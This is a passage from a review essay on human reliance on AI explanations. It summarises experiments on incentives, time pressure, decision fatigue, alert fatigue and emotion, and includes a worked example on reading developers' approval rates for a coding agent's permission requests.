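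People can also misjudge what an explanation would do for them and skip one that was worth their time. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a person who has used an AI assistant for weeks, feels sure of how it works, and stops reading its explanations. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, could have a similar effect by making an error seem less likely than it is.

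This broader account is weak because it can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Researchers can attribute reading an explanation that has no practical use to curiosity, and ignoring a useful one to fear. To test the account, they would have to measure people's motives before observing what they read.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers asked 698 people in the United States to imagine one of six situations in which an AI made a decision or prediction about them, and then to rank six styles of explanation. In most situations, people ranked a complete list of the reasons highly. Those who imagined being refused a loan preferred an explanation of what would have changed the outcome, or a comparison with a successful applicant. This fits the instrumental motive, since both give a refused applicant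 some idea of what to do next. In their comments, 135 participants judged the explanations by whether they mentioned particular factors, often ones they already believed were important. One wrote "Income matters" about the loan. People who look for confirmation in this way may be satisfied with an explanation without checking whether it is correct. But everyone in the study was given the explanations, so the rankings show which ones people liked, not which they would have looked for.

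### Do higher stakes make people check more?

If people weigh effort against reward, they should check more carefully when more depends on the decision. The evidence for this is strongest when the person deciding has money at stake, but even then the effect depends on the task and on what the person is paid for.

In the maze experiment, higher pay reduced overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments in which people could decline to answer. With money at stake, participants asked for the AI's advice less often and gave more correct answers when it was available. Money made no difference to their accuracy when they had no access to advice. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. It also suggests that higher stakes can turn people away from the AI altogether, and people who never ask for advice won't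 read the reasons for it.

Higher pay may achieve less in other tasks, because extra effort is more likely to succeed in some tasks than in others. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online work in which performance pay improved quality only where extra effort could improve the result. Anyone who traces a path for long enough will find the wall, but a fact-checker can search for another ten minutes and still not know whether a sentence is true. In the inequality, a bonus raises V, but this has little effect when d is small.

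Changing what people see is an alternative to paying them more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Some had help from a second AI that searched the web. One group saw only its search results and quotations, without its verdict or reasoning. On a set of difficult sentences, this group was right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people with no assistance. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the group was right 64.0% of the time and people without assistance 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups that also saw the verdict and reasoning did better still when the AI was right (84–86%), but worse than people without assistance when it was wrong. One explanation, based on the cost-benefit account,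 is that people who saw no verdict had no answer to copy, so they had to use the evidence.

The search results and quotations no longer helped in a later round, after the pool of workers had gained practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Similarly, the highlighted path was of little use in easy mazes, which people could solve without it.

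The effect of a bonus depends on what it rewards. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted images with help from an AI that gave an answer and a confidence level but no explanation. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 6 pence if they had worked it out themselves, but the extra payment applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, while the bonus that applied to every image encouraged people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of good answers. A bank that rewarded officers for every override might likewise get more overrides without better decisions. Some incentives may also give people a reason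 to avoid explanations.

Serious situations can also motivate people who have no money at stake. In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, people who imagined a loan refusal or a worrying medical diagnosis said they were more motivated to look into the information than people who imagined a film recommendation. But the medical situations made people feel less able to make sense of the information, and a time-critical prediction from a driving app made them feel they had less opportunity to consider their options. In the inequality, motivation corresponds roughly to V, ability to d, and lack of opportunity to c. People may therefore get less out of an explanation in the situations where they most want to read one.

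This is weak evidence about behaviour. Participants rated themselves on five-point scales after reading a short story, and the researchers did not measure whether greater motivation led anyone to read more carefully. The stories also differed in ways other than their stakes. Medical tests are less familiar than films, and a refusal is bad news as well as important.

In both the loan and medical stories, the harm would fall on the person reading. An officer deciding on someone else's loan, or a soldier deciding whether to fire, has a moral rather than a personal reason to be careful. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated the soldier's decision in two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing either enemies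 or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard the robot to 53.8% when it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They changed their decision about whether to kill in about two-thirds of these cases (61.9% and 66.7%).

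These figures are alarming, but they don't show that people ignore explanations when lives are at stake, because the robot gave an opinion without reasons. Participants couldn't check that opinion against the marked image either, since it was no longer on the screen. They were also unsure of their own memory, with an average confidence of about 55%, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable when they can't test what it says. Their mistake was to believe the robot was capable even though it had warned them that it could be wrong.

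Holbrook and colleagues did not run a version with trivial consequences, so their experiments can't show whether the thought of killing made people more or less careful. It may have mattered, because participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Participants were more cautious about mistaking civilians for enemies, but they still followed random advice.

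*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found much more scepticism. Participants who received moral advice from a robot often questioned its authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer", one wrote. None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. This evidence comes from participants' written accounts of their decisions, and people who defer to a machine may not say so, or even notice. Holbrook's participants also had a very different task. They were trying to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and a machine could plausibly be better at that. People weighing lives against moral principles may see no reason to think that a computer's answer would be better than their own.

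## What do time pressure and fatigue do to attention?

A loan officer who checks the software's explanations at nine in the morning may skip them at four in the afternoon. Fatigue is only one possible cause. If the queue is long, she has too little time for each application. After seven hours of decisions, she may struggle to concentrate even when the queue is short. And if she has seen "short credit history" on hundreds of screens, she may no longer take it in, even when she is rested.

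Researchers study these problems as time pressure, decision fatigue and habituation. Each predicts a different pattern of reading.

| Problem | Expected pattern | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | She skims or skips the reasons whenever time is short, even on the first case of the day | More time for each case |
| Decision fatigue | She reads less as the shift goes on, even when nobody is hurrying her | Rest |
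| Habituation | She stops reading messages she has seen often but still reads an unfamiliar one | Fewer repeats, or a different message |

Researchers have rarely tested these predictions by measuring reading. In the main experiments on time pressure, participants had an explanation on the screen, but the researchers recorded only what participants decided and how long they took. The large field studies of fatigue and repeated alerts concern nurses and doctors who had no AI explanation to read.

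### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquilisers. Low blood pressure was not on its list of symptoms, but the alien had brain fog, which caused low blood pressure under another rule. Participants had to find such links to reach the best answer.

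The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation named the linking symptom, such as low blood pressure. One group saw the recommendation and explanation with the puzzle (a one-step workflow), and another saw them after giving their own first answer (a two-step workflow). A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three arrangements.

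The researchers created time pressure with two on-screen clocks. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. Participants could carry on after the 60 seconds ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. Participants in the one-step group accepted the AI's wrong or second-best advice 51% of the time without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the clocks on tended to keep working quickly after they were turned off, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This also suggests that once people have learned to rush, giving them more time may not be enough to make them careful again.

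The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who had the clocks either for the whole 20 minutes or not at all. The table shows the results without the clocks, then with them.

| Arrangement | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, then 0.51 | 86, then 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77, then 0.74 | 76, then 41 | 41%, then 59% |
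| Advice after a first answer | 0.79, then 0.76 | 79, then 55 | 36%, then 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73, then 0.73 | 76, then 54 | 50%, then 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle. Yet their accuracy hardly fell, and they still did slightly better than the AI, which scored 0.70 on its own. Accuracy held up partly because Swaroop and colleagues gave half a mark for the second-best medicine but counted accepting it as overreliance. Following the AI was also a sensible way to save time, since people who had no AI did much worse under pressure. However, participants under time pressure also accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

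These figures don't show whether participants stopped reading the explanations. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so participants could have saved the time on any part of the puzzle. Reading the explanation would not always have prevented overreliance. When the AI recommended a second-best medicine, its explanation was true, and a participant who checked it would have found that the medicine worked. They had to go back to the rules to find a better one.

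Some people relied on the AI much more than others and tended to keep doing so. The researchers divided participants into high- and low-overreliance halves. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the clocks. In the first experiment, behaviour in the opening block predicted later behaviour only if that block had been timed. On hard puzzles under time pressure, high-overreliance participants who received the mixture scored about 70% when the advice came after their first answer and 55% when it came with the puzzle. This comparison was exploratory and involved a small part of the sample.

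### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals who know their task well might cope better with a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure that laboratories need before some genetic tests. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate, markings on the cells it had detected, and example images that explained its reasoning. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

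The researchers counted how often experts crossed from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

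The countdown appeared to increase the AI's overall influence. On a scale from 0 (no reliance) to 1 (complete reliance), the experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. But this measure ignores the direction of a change. Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, the AI suggests 40%, and two weeks later the expert says 20%. Her reliance is scored as 0.33, even though she moved away from the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and that alone could raise the score. In a second analysis, which accounted for direction, the AI's estimate also had more weight under time pressure (0.48 compared with 0.41). But no group repeated the task without the AI, so it is hard to tell how much the experts' answers would have changed anyway.

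*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports a different analysis of what appears to be the same experiment. Experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own mistaken one, so that one error reinforced the other. The researchers expected the countdown to make this worse, because earlier studies had found that people in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the countdown weakened the pattern, even though it increased reliance on the AI. The experts may have had too little time to form an opinion for the AI to confirm.

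### Hurried people take the quickest option

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion, using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. People who had less time to consider the suggestion were more likely to stick to their own answer. The effect of hurrying the first answer depended on the task.

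The workflow may explain why these results differ from those for the aliens. Time pressure may push people towards whatever takes least effort, which is accepting the advice if it arrives with the case, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one. The design of the software would then determine whether time pressure leads to overreliance or underreliance. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate at the start of the second round, two weeks after their own first estimates, so their situation was closer to a one-step workflow. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because overreliance also rose slightly in Swaroop and colleagues' two-step group. However, people in that group were under time pressure for both their first and second answers, which makes the effects difficult to separate.

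A deadline may also change how useful an explanation is. Beretta and Rinzivillo write that time pressure increases compliance with AI suggestions regardless of the explanation's quality, citing a 2025 workshop paper by Ambika Shahu and colleagues. Greinecker, a coauthor of that paper, ran an experiment on the same subject for a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (2025). Greinecker gave 239 people pages from *Where's Waldo?*, the picture books in which readers search a crowded scene for one man, and an AI suggested whether Waldo was in the picture. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's confidence, a visual explanation, or both. The visual explanation was modeled on a common method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

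With a time limit, people made more mistakes, felt less confident and followed the AI more. The visual explanations also increased compliance and made people faster, but not more accurate. They increased compliance mainly when the AI correctly classified Waldo as present or wrongly classified him as absent. This pattern makes sense if people looked at the highlighting, because they could check a highlighted spot for Waldo, but no highlighted spot could prove that he was absent. Greinecker warns that such explanations might similarly mislead a doctor into accepting that a patient has no tumour.

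The thesis experiment supports the claim that time pressure increases compliance. It does not show that the quality of the explanation makes no difference, because it compared different kinds of explanation rather than good and bad ones.

### Do people stop checking as the day goes on?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is mentally tiring, so people decide less well after making many of them. The best-known evidence is a study of parole judges, who were much more likely to release prisoners whose cases they heard in the morning or just after a food break. Other researchers have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioid painkillers later in the day. Many people conclude from such findings that tired decision-makers stop checking and choose whatever is easy or safe.

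Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Most of the studies searched existing records for patterns without specifying in advance what would count as fatigue or as its effect, so almost any pattern could seem to fit. For example, if nurses' phone calls get shorter during a shift, they may be gathering less information, but if the calls get longer, they may be thinking more slowly. Comparing earlier cases with later ones can also mislead, because afternoon patients may differ from morning patients. Critics of the parole study have argued that it probably overestimated the effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

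Andersson and colleagues tested the idea on specialist nurses at a Swedish telephone service that advises callers on how urgently they need care. They first explored 203,100 judgements by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons. They then fixed their hypotheses and methods, and the journal accepted this plan before they ran the main test.

One comparison used the period when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Calls then went to available nurses essentially at random, but some nurses had been working for hours while others had just started. The other compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods. In the researchers' model, a tired nurse needs more effort to take in information, so she finds out less about the caller and relies more on what she already expects. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would choose the rating they usually gave even more often, and would also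 rate cases as more urgent, since that is the safe choice when a serious illness is hard to rule out.

Neither prediction held. In each of the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. That figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how large the effect might be. This is much better evidence than most earlier studies provide, because the researchers chose the tests in advance and compared nurses taking similar calls. The results do not rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in certain kinds of work.

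The result gives us reason to doubt that the loan officer checks less at four o'clock simply because she has made many decisions. But it doesn't settle whether fatigue changes how people read AI explanations. The researchers looked at nurses' ratings, and a nurse could listen less carefully and still give similar ratings on average. Nurses also have to question the caller to do their job, whereas the officer can finish an application without opening the panel of reasons. If tired people cut back on optional work first, they might read fewer explanations before their decisions changed. To find out, researchers would need to record what people read at different points in a shift.

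Lack of sleep is a separate problem from a long run of decisions, and we can learn little about it from the nurses' results. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* concerns military operators who search images of the seabed for threats with automated help. They have often been awake for a long time when they start searching, because they must first go out on the water to collect the images. The paper cites earlier research showing that sleep loss can make it harder to stay vigilant during a long visual search. That is a good reason to worry about night shifts, but missing a threat in an image is different from deciding not to read an AI's explanation.

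### Repeated alerts

Electronic health records in hospitals have long interrupted doctors with advice, such as warnings about dangerous drug combinations and reminders about vaccinations and tests. Studies have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue".

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that people use the term "alert fatigue" for two different processes. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. The other is desensitisation (psychologists would normally call it habituation), in which an alert works well when it is new and gradually loses its effect. The difference matters because removing useless alerts should reduce overload, while changing an alert's appearance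 should help with desensitisation.

The study covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year.

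Clinicians' acceptance of alerts did not vary with their number of patients or visits, which counts against the idea that being busy is enough to make people accept fewer. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not fall steadily after their introduction, as it would have if clinicians were becoming desensitised. In an earlier study, however, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

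The results on repeated reminders fit overload, but other explanations are possible. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who get many reminders per visit may have sicker patients, and may reasonably put off a routine test to deal with something more urgent. An ignored reminder may also return at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repetition as well as result from it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

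Timing and relevance also affect whether people attend to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. Such a person would accept very few alerts, but the reason would be a low opinion of them, not fatigue.

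More direct evidence on attention comes mostly from self-reports. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study can't show that the alerts caused these differences, because it relied partly on self-reports and observed the nurses at only one point in time.

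### Why an approval rate says little about attention

An override rate doesn't measure how many alerts clinicians read. A doctor may dismiss a warning about two drugs without reading it, or because she has read it and knows that this patient has taken both safely for years. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are often justified, although some have led to serious harm.

The same difficulty arises when people approve almost everything. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software, and it may need the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. If a developer approves 97% of these requests, that doesn't by itself show that he has stopped reading them, because a careful reader should also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are sound.

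Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do damage. The table compares three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Sound requests approved (of 980) | Harmful requests approved (of 20) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 970 | 2 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything unread | 980 | 20 | 100% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 28 at random | about 953 | about 19 | 97.2% |

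The careful developer stops 18 of the harmful requests, while the one who refuses at random stops about one, even though they have the same approval rate. The developer who approves everything has an approval rate less than three percentage points higher than theirs.

A rise in approvals over several months is just as ambiguous, because the developer may have become habituated to the prompts, he may have learned which commands are safe, or the agent may have improved. Quick approvals don't prove inattention either, since a glance is enough for a command that only lists the files in a folder. To tell whether he is paying attention, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful and how many of those he approved.

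## How do emotions change the use of explanations?

A loan officer's willingness to check an explanation may also depend on how she feels. If she nearly had a car accident on the way to work and is still shaken when she opens her first file, psychologists call her emotion incidental, meaning that something other than the task caused it. If the software marks an application "suspected fraud" and its reasons alarm her, the emotion is integral, meaning that the task or the explanation caused it. Designers can also word an explanation to produce a feeling, for example by adding a reassuring sentence.

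Much of the experimental evidence comes from one German project, TRR 318's *Project A03* at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. Most of its experiments use the same task. Participants choose between lotteries with different amounts of risk. An AI then suggests how much risk suits them, based on what they have said about themselves, and they choose again. Because the best choice depends on the person, these experiments can show whether emotion makes people follow advice more or less, but not whether it makes them better or worse at catching errors.

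### Calm and agitated readers

Lammert, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in XAI*, gave the lottery task to 742 people and compared four ways of justifying the AI's suggestion. A "transparent" explanation listed every feature behind the suggestion, while a "guided" one listed only the top three. An "authoritarian" explanation was an instruction in a commanding tone, and an "emotional" one was a warning that people's feelings might have influenced their first choice. Neither included any features. A fifth group got no explanation.

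People relied on the AI more when it gave a guided explanation than when it gave a transparent one or none. But among people who followed the advice, those who had seen no explanation reported more trust in the AI than those who had seen a guided, emotional or authoritarian one.

In *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment to test whether these effects depend on how people feel. They split participants at the median level of arousal. The calmer half followed the advice more when it came without an explanation than when it came with a guided one, while the more aroused half followed it more with the guided explanation. Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant participants felt, made no consistent difference.

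The researchers think arousal reduces people's capacity to process information, so a short list of reasons suits aroused people best. One result doesn't fit this well. *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that summarises the project's experiments, reports that aroused participants also relied on the AI more when they saw the emotional explanation. That explanation gave none of the features behind the suggestion, so there was nothing in it to process more easily. Aroused people may have been responding to the hint that their feelings had misled them, or just to the presence of a justification.

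The experiment also can't show that arousal caused the difference. The researchers measured arousal in an emotionally neutral setting and did not try to raise it. People in the "high arousal" half were therefore only more aroused than the typical participant, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

Lammert later tested a much stronger emotion in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*. Every participant went through a procedure designed to make them angry, then did the lottery task with a guided explanation, an emotional one or none. They relied on the AI more with either kind of explanation than with none. This agrees with the results for aroused people in the earlier experiment, but Lammert had no calm group for comparison. Guided explanations had also increased reliance in the 742-person experiment, which had no procedure to make participants angry,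 so anger may have had nothing to do with the increase.

### Is there a happy medium?

A more recent experiment suggests that people follow AI recommendations less often when they are moderately aroused than when their arousal is low or high. Paderborn University's press release *Between excitement and composure* describes the experiment, which Maurice Pape, Olesja Lammert and Kirsten Thommes reported in a 2026 conference paper. The researchers asked 73 people to imagine situations that would put them in different emotional states. One group then worked on a task that could be solved and the other on a task that could not. The researchers measured participants' heart rates and asked them how they felt.

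This could fit with the results of Thommes and colleagues. Calm people may accept advice because nothing prompts them to question it, which would explain why they don't need reasons. Highly aroused people may accept it because they can't concentrate enough to work out an alternative, and a short justification reassures them. People in the middle would be alert enough to doubt the advice and composed enough to act on their doubts. This is speculation, and the researchers are still testing whether people at either extreme are less interested in explanations.

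The experiments are also hard to compare because dividing people at the median can hide a U-shape completely. Suppose arousal, A, runs from 0 to 10 and the share of people who follow the advice is

0.6 − 0.12A + 0.012A²

At either end of the arousal scale, 60% of people follow the advice, compared with 30% in the middle. If participants are spread evenly along the scale, the calmer half and the more aroused half both average 40%, so a researcher who compared the two halves would conclude that arousal makes no difference. The "high" arousal group in a neutral experiment might also fall in the middle of a scale that included people who were really frightened or angry.

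Researchers often look for a U-shape by testing whether the squared term is positive, as it is here (0.012). That isn't enough. Consider

0.8 − 0.12A + 0.005A²

The squared term is positive again, but the curve reaches its lowest point at A = 12, which is outside the 0 to 10 scale. Within the scale, following falls throughout, from 80% to 10%. To establish a U-shape, researchers need to show that following falls over the lower part of the range and rises over the upper part, with enough people in each part to rule out chance. If the 73 participants were divided equally into low, moderate and high arousal, each group would have about 24 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

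Researchers would also need to change arousal without changing anything else. Failing at an unsolvable task may agitate people, but it may also make them doubt their own ability, and that doubt alone is a reason to take advice.

Even if the U-shape were well established, it would not explain why moderately aroused people follow advice less. The press release describes them as scrutinising the AI more critically, but they could equally have been more stubborn. An experiment that gave people both right and wrong advice could show which explanation is correct.

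### When the explanation causes the emotion

Emotion might also affect how well people take in an AI's explanation. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 24 students at Bielefeld University.

The students first answered about ten questions about themselves, on topics such as their health, political orientation and satisfaction with life. They then spent five minutes reliving a real event that had made them either afraid or happy, and made a first choice in the lottery task. Flobi, an animated robot head on a screen, suggested a level of risk and went through the answers it was based on one at a time. For example, it told some students, "Because your political orientation is rather left, you are presumably less risk-friendly". After choosing again, the students named as many of the features Flobi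 had mentioned as they could remember. To measure understanding, the researchers then had them sort the features by whether each had raised or lowered Flobi's estimate of their willingness to take risks.

While Flobi was talking, software estimated each student's arousal from video of their face. The researchers counted an emotional reaction whenever the estimate jumped well above its level in the preceding half-second:

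z = (current arousal − recent average) / recent standard deviation

A z value above 2.5 counted as a reaction. This measure picks up sudden changes, so a student who was tense throughout might show no reactions.

Richter and colleagues later published results from a larger sample. That sample appears to include the original students, so the results are not an independent replication. In the table, p is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

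| | First version | Enlarged version |
|---|---|---|
| People in the fear and happiness groups | 15 and 9 | 20 and 23 |
| Difference between groups in features recalled | Not significant (p = .69) | Not significant (p = .75) |
| Link between emotional reactions and understanding (log-odds) | −0.45 (p = .015) | −0.31 (p = .022) |
| Fear group's agreement with a wrong explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Happiness group's agreement with a wrong explanation | 44% | 57% |

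The lack of a difference in recall is weak evidence that fear has no effect on memory. With groups of 15 and 9, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. With the larger groups, this threshold is still about 0.9, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

People understood a feature less well if they had reacted emotionally while Flobi explained it. On the enlarged version's estimate, someone with a 70% chance of sorting a feature correctly would have about a 63% chance after one more reaction. Richter and colleagues conclude that too much arousal hinders understanding. But poor understanding could instead have caused the reactions, because a confusing explanation can make a person frown or raise their eyebrows. Some participants also commented aloud during the explanation, and the movement of their faces might have affected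 the software's estimate.

The wrong explanation in the table came from a programming error, which made Flobi misreport how most participants' attitude towards the future had affected its assessment. Richter and colleagues had expected frightened people to be suspicious, so they were surprised that the fear group agreed with the wrong explanation more.

The fear group may have remembered Flobi's statement better, rather than been less critical of it. Participants had to say what effect each feature had had on Flobi's assessment, so someone who noticed the mistake but remembered the statement accurately would give the same answer as someone who believed it. Richter and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that frightened people remembered their own attitude to the future as gloomier than it had been, and happy people remembered theirs as brighter. In that case, an error about some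 other feature, such as health or gender, might have produced no difference between the groups.

The gap could also be due to chance. In the enlarged version, it is between 16 of 20 people (80%) and 13 of 23 (57%). If fear made no difference, there would be about a 12% chance of a gap at least this large (Fisher's exact test).

Richter and colleagues also looked at every feature that participants had said was wrong, including some that Flobi had explained correctly. The fear group understood these features significantly less well than the happiness group (p = .040). The researchers' explanation is that noticing an error pushed the arousal people already felt too high. The analysis seems to treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

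The arousal data don't support this explanation very well either. On a five-point scale, the fear group's median arousal was only 2, compared with 1 in the happiness group. Flobi's account of people's attitude towards the future, which contained the programming error, was also among the explanations that caused the fewest emotional reactions. About 30% of participants reacted to it, compared with almost 60% for current life satisfaction. The two groups rated their feelings as equally pleasant, so "fear" and "happiness" may be misleading names for a slightly more aroused group and a slightly calmer one.

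Seeing an AI's reasons doesn't always affect mood. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions after seeing recommendations from a human, an AI or an AI that gave its reasoning. A control group received no recommendations. The researchers expected recommendations to cause inner conflict, especially when the AI gave reasons. Instead, positive feelings declined by similar amounts in all groups, and participants found the task equally demanding whatever the source of the recommendation. Since the control group's mood also declined, the experiment itself is the most likely cause, perhaps because the decisions were unpleasant or people got bored.

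### Explanations written to reassure

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, tested whether it helps for a self-driving car to reassure its passengers as well as explain its actions. They showed 270 people simulated videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or making an emergency stop. Each participant saw one of these situations three times, with a different message each time, in random order. In one video, the car announced only what it was doing. In another, it also gave a neutral reason, which the researchers call a rational explanation. In the third, it gave the same reason with soothing, empathetic words, which they call an affective explanation.

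Participants felt most positive about the affective explanation. On average, they rated it 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than the rational explanation and 0.37 points higher than no explanation. Compared with no explanation, the affective explanation lowered the perceived risk of the drive by 0.34 points and the rational one by 0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soothing words therefore improved people's mood without clearly making them feel safer than the reason alone did. Neither kind of explanation made people more willing to use a self-driving car.

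Jin and colleagues see these results as support for adding emotional language to explanations. But feeling safer is useful to a person who is supposed to supervise the system only if the system is safe. On the cost-benefit account, reassurance could reduce checking by making errors seem less likely. We can't tell from the experiment whether this happens, because participants only watched videos and filled in ratings. They could not take over from the car, and the researchers did not report testing whether people noticed a mistake.

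Participants were more satisfied with the explanations in the emergency-braking and lane-changing videos than in the one where the car followed another vehicle. Jin and colleagues interpret this as people wanting more transparency when the risk is higher. But risk ratings did not differ between the three situations, so the videos may not have made the emergency feel dangerous. Different people watched each situation, and the analysis appears to treat each person's three ratings as independent, which could exaggerate differences between situations.

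An explanation can also affect people's feelings without using emotional language. In *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, 123 people identified animal and plant species with help from an AI that explained its recommendations. After each trial they rated their emotions, trust in the AI and satisfaction with the explanation. People who felt happy and trusting reported more trust and satisfaction and accepted more of the AI's recommendations. People who felt anxious and suspicious were less satisfied.

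The paper's conclusion that trust and reliance can develop only from positive emotions goes well beyond this evidence. People who report a trusting emotion would be expected to report trust too. The researchers did not try to change participants' emotions, and participants rated them after each trial, so a person might have felt pleased because the AI's answer looked right. To find out whether the feeling itself matters, researchers would have to vary people's mood while keeping the recommendations and reasons the same.

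The interviews that followed the experiment are more informative. They suggested that people's emotions came mainly from the explanation's design and presentation, not the information in it. Some people were also satisfied because the explanation had helped them see the AI's limitations. Seeing those limitations would be useful to the loan officer, although it might make her uneasy about the software.

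### Explanations written to counter an emotion

If emotion distorts people's decisions, an AI could try to correct for it. *Emotional Debiasing Explanations for Decisions in HCI* (Schütze, Lammert and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the lottery task. Participants relived an anxious or happy event and then received an explanation intended to counteract the emotion's effect on their choice. Only 26% changed their decision, and some of those moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Lammert's dissertation gives the number who changed their decision as six, which implies a sample of about 23.

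The researchers started from the appraisal-tendency framework, a psychological theory that each emotion shapes how people see events in its own way. It predicts that anxious people will avoid risk because they see the future as uncertain, while happy people will accept risk because they feel more certain. The trend in the experiment was the opposite. This is a serious problem for any attempt to correct for emotion, because an explanation that pushes anxious people towards more risk will make matters worse if anxiety has already led them to take too much.

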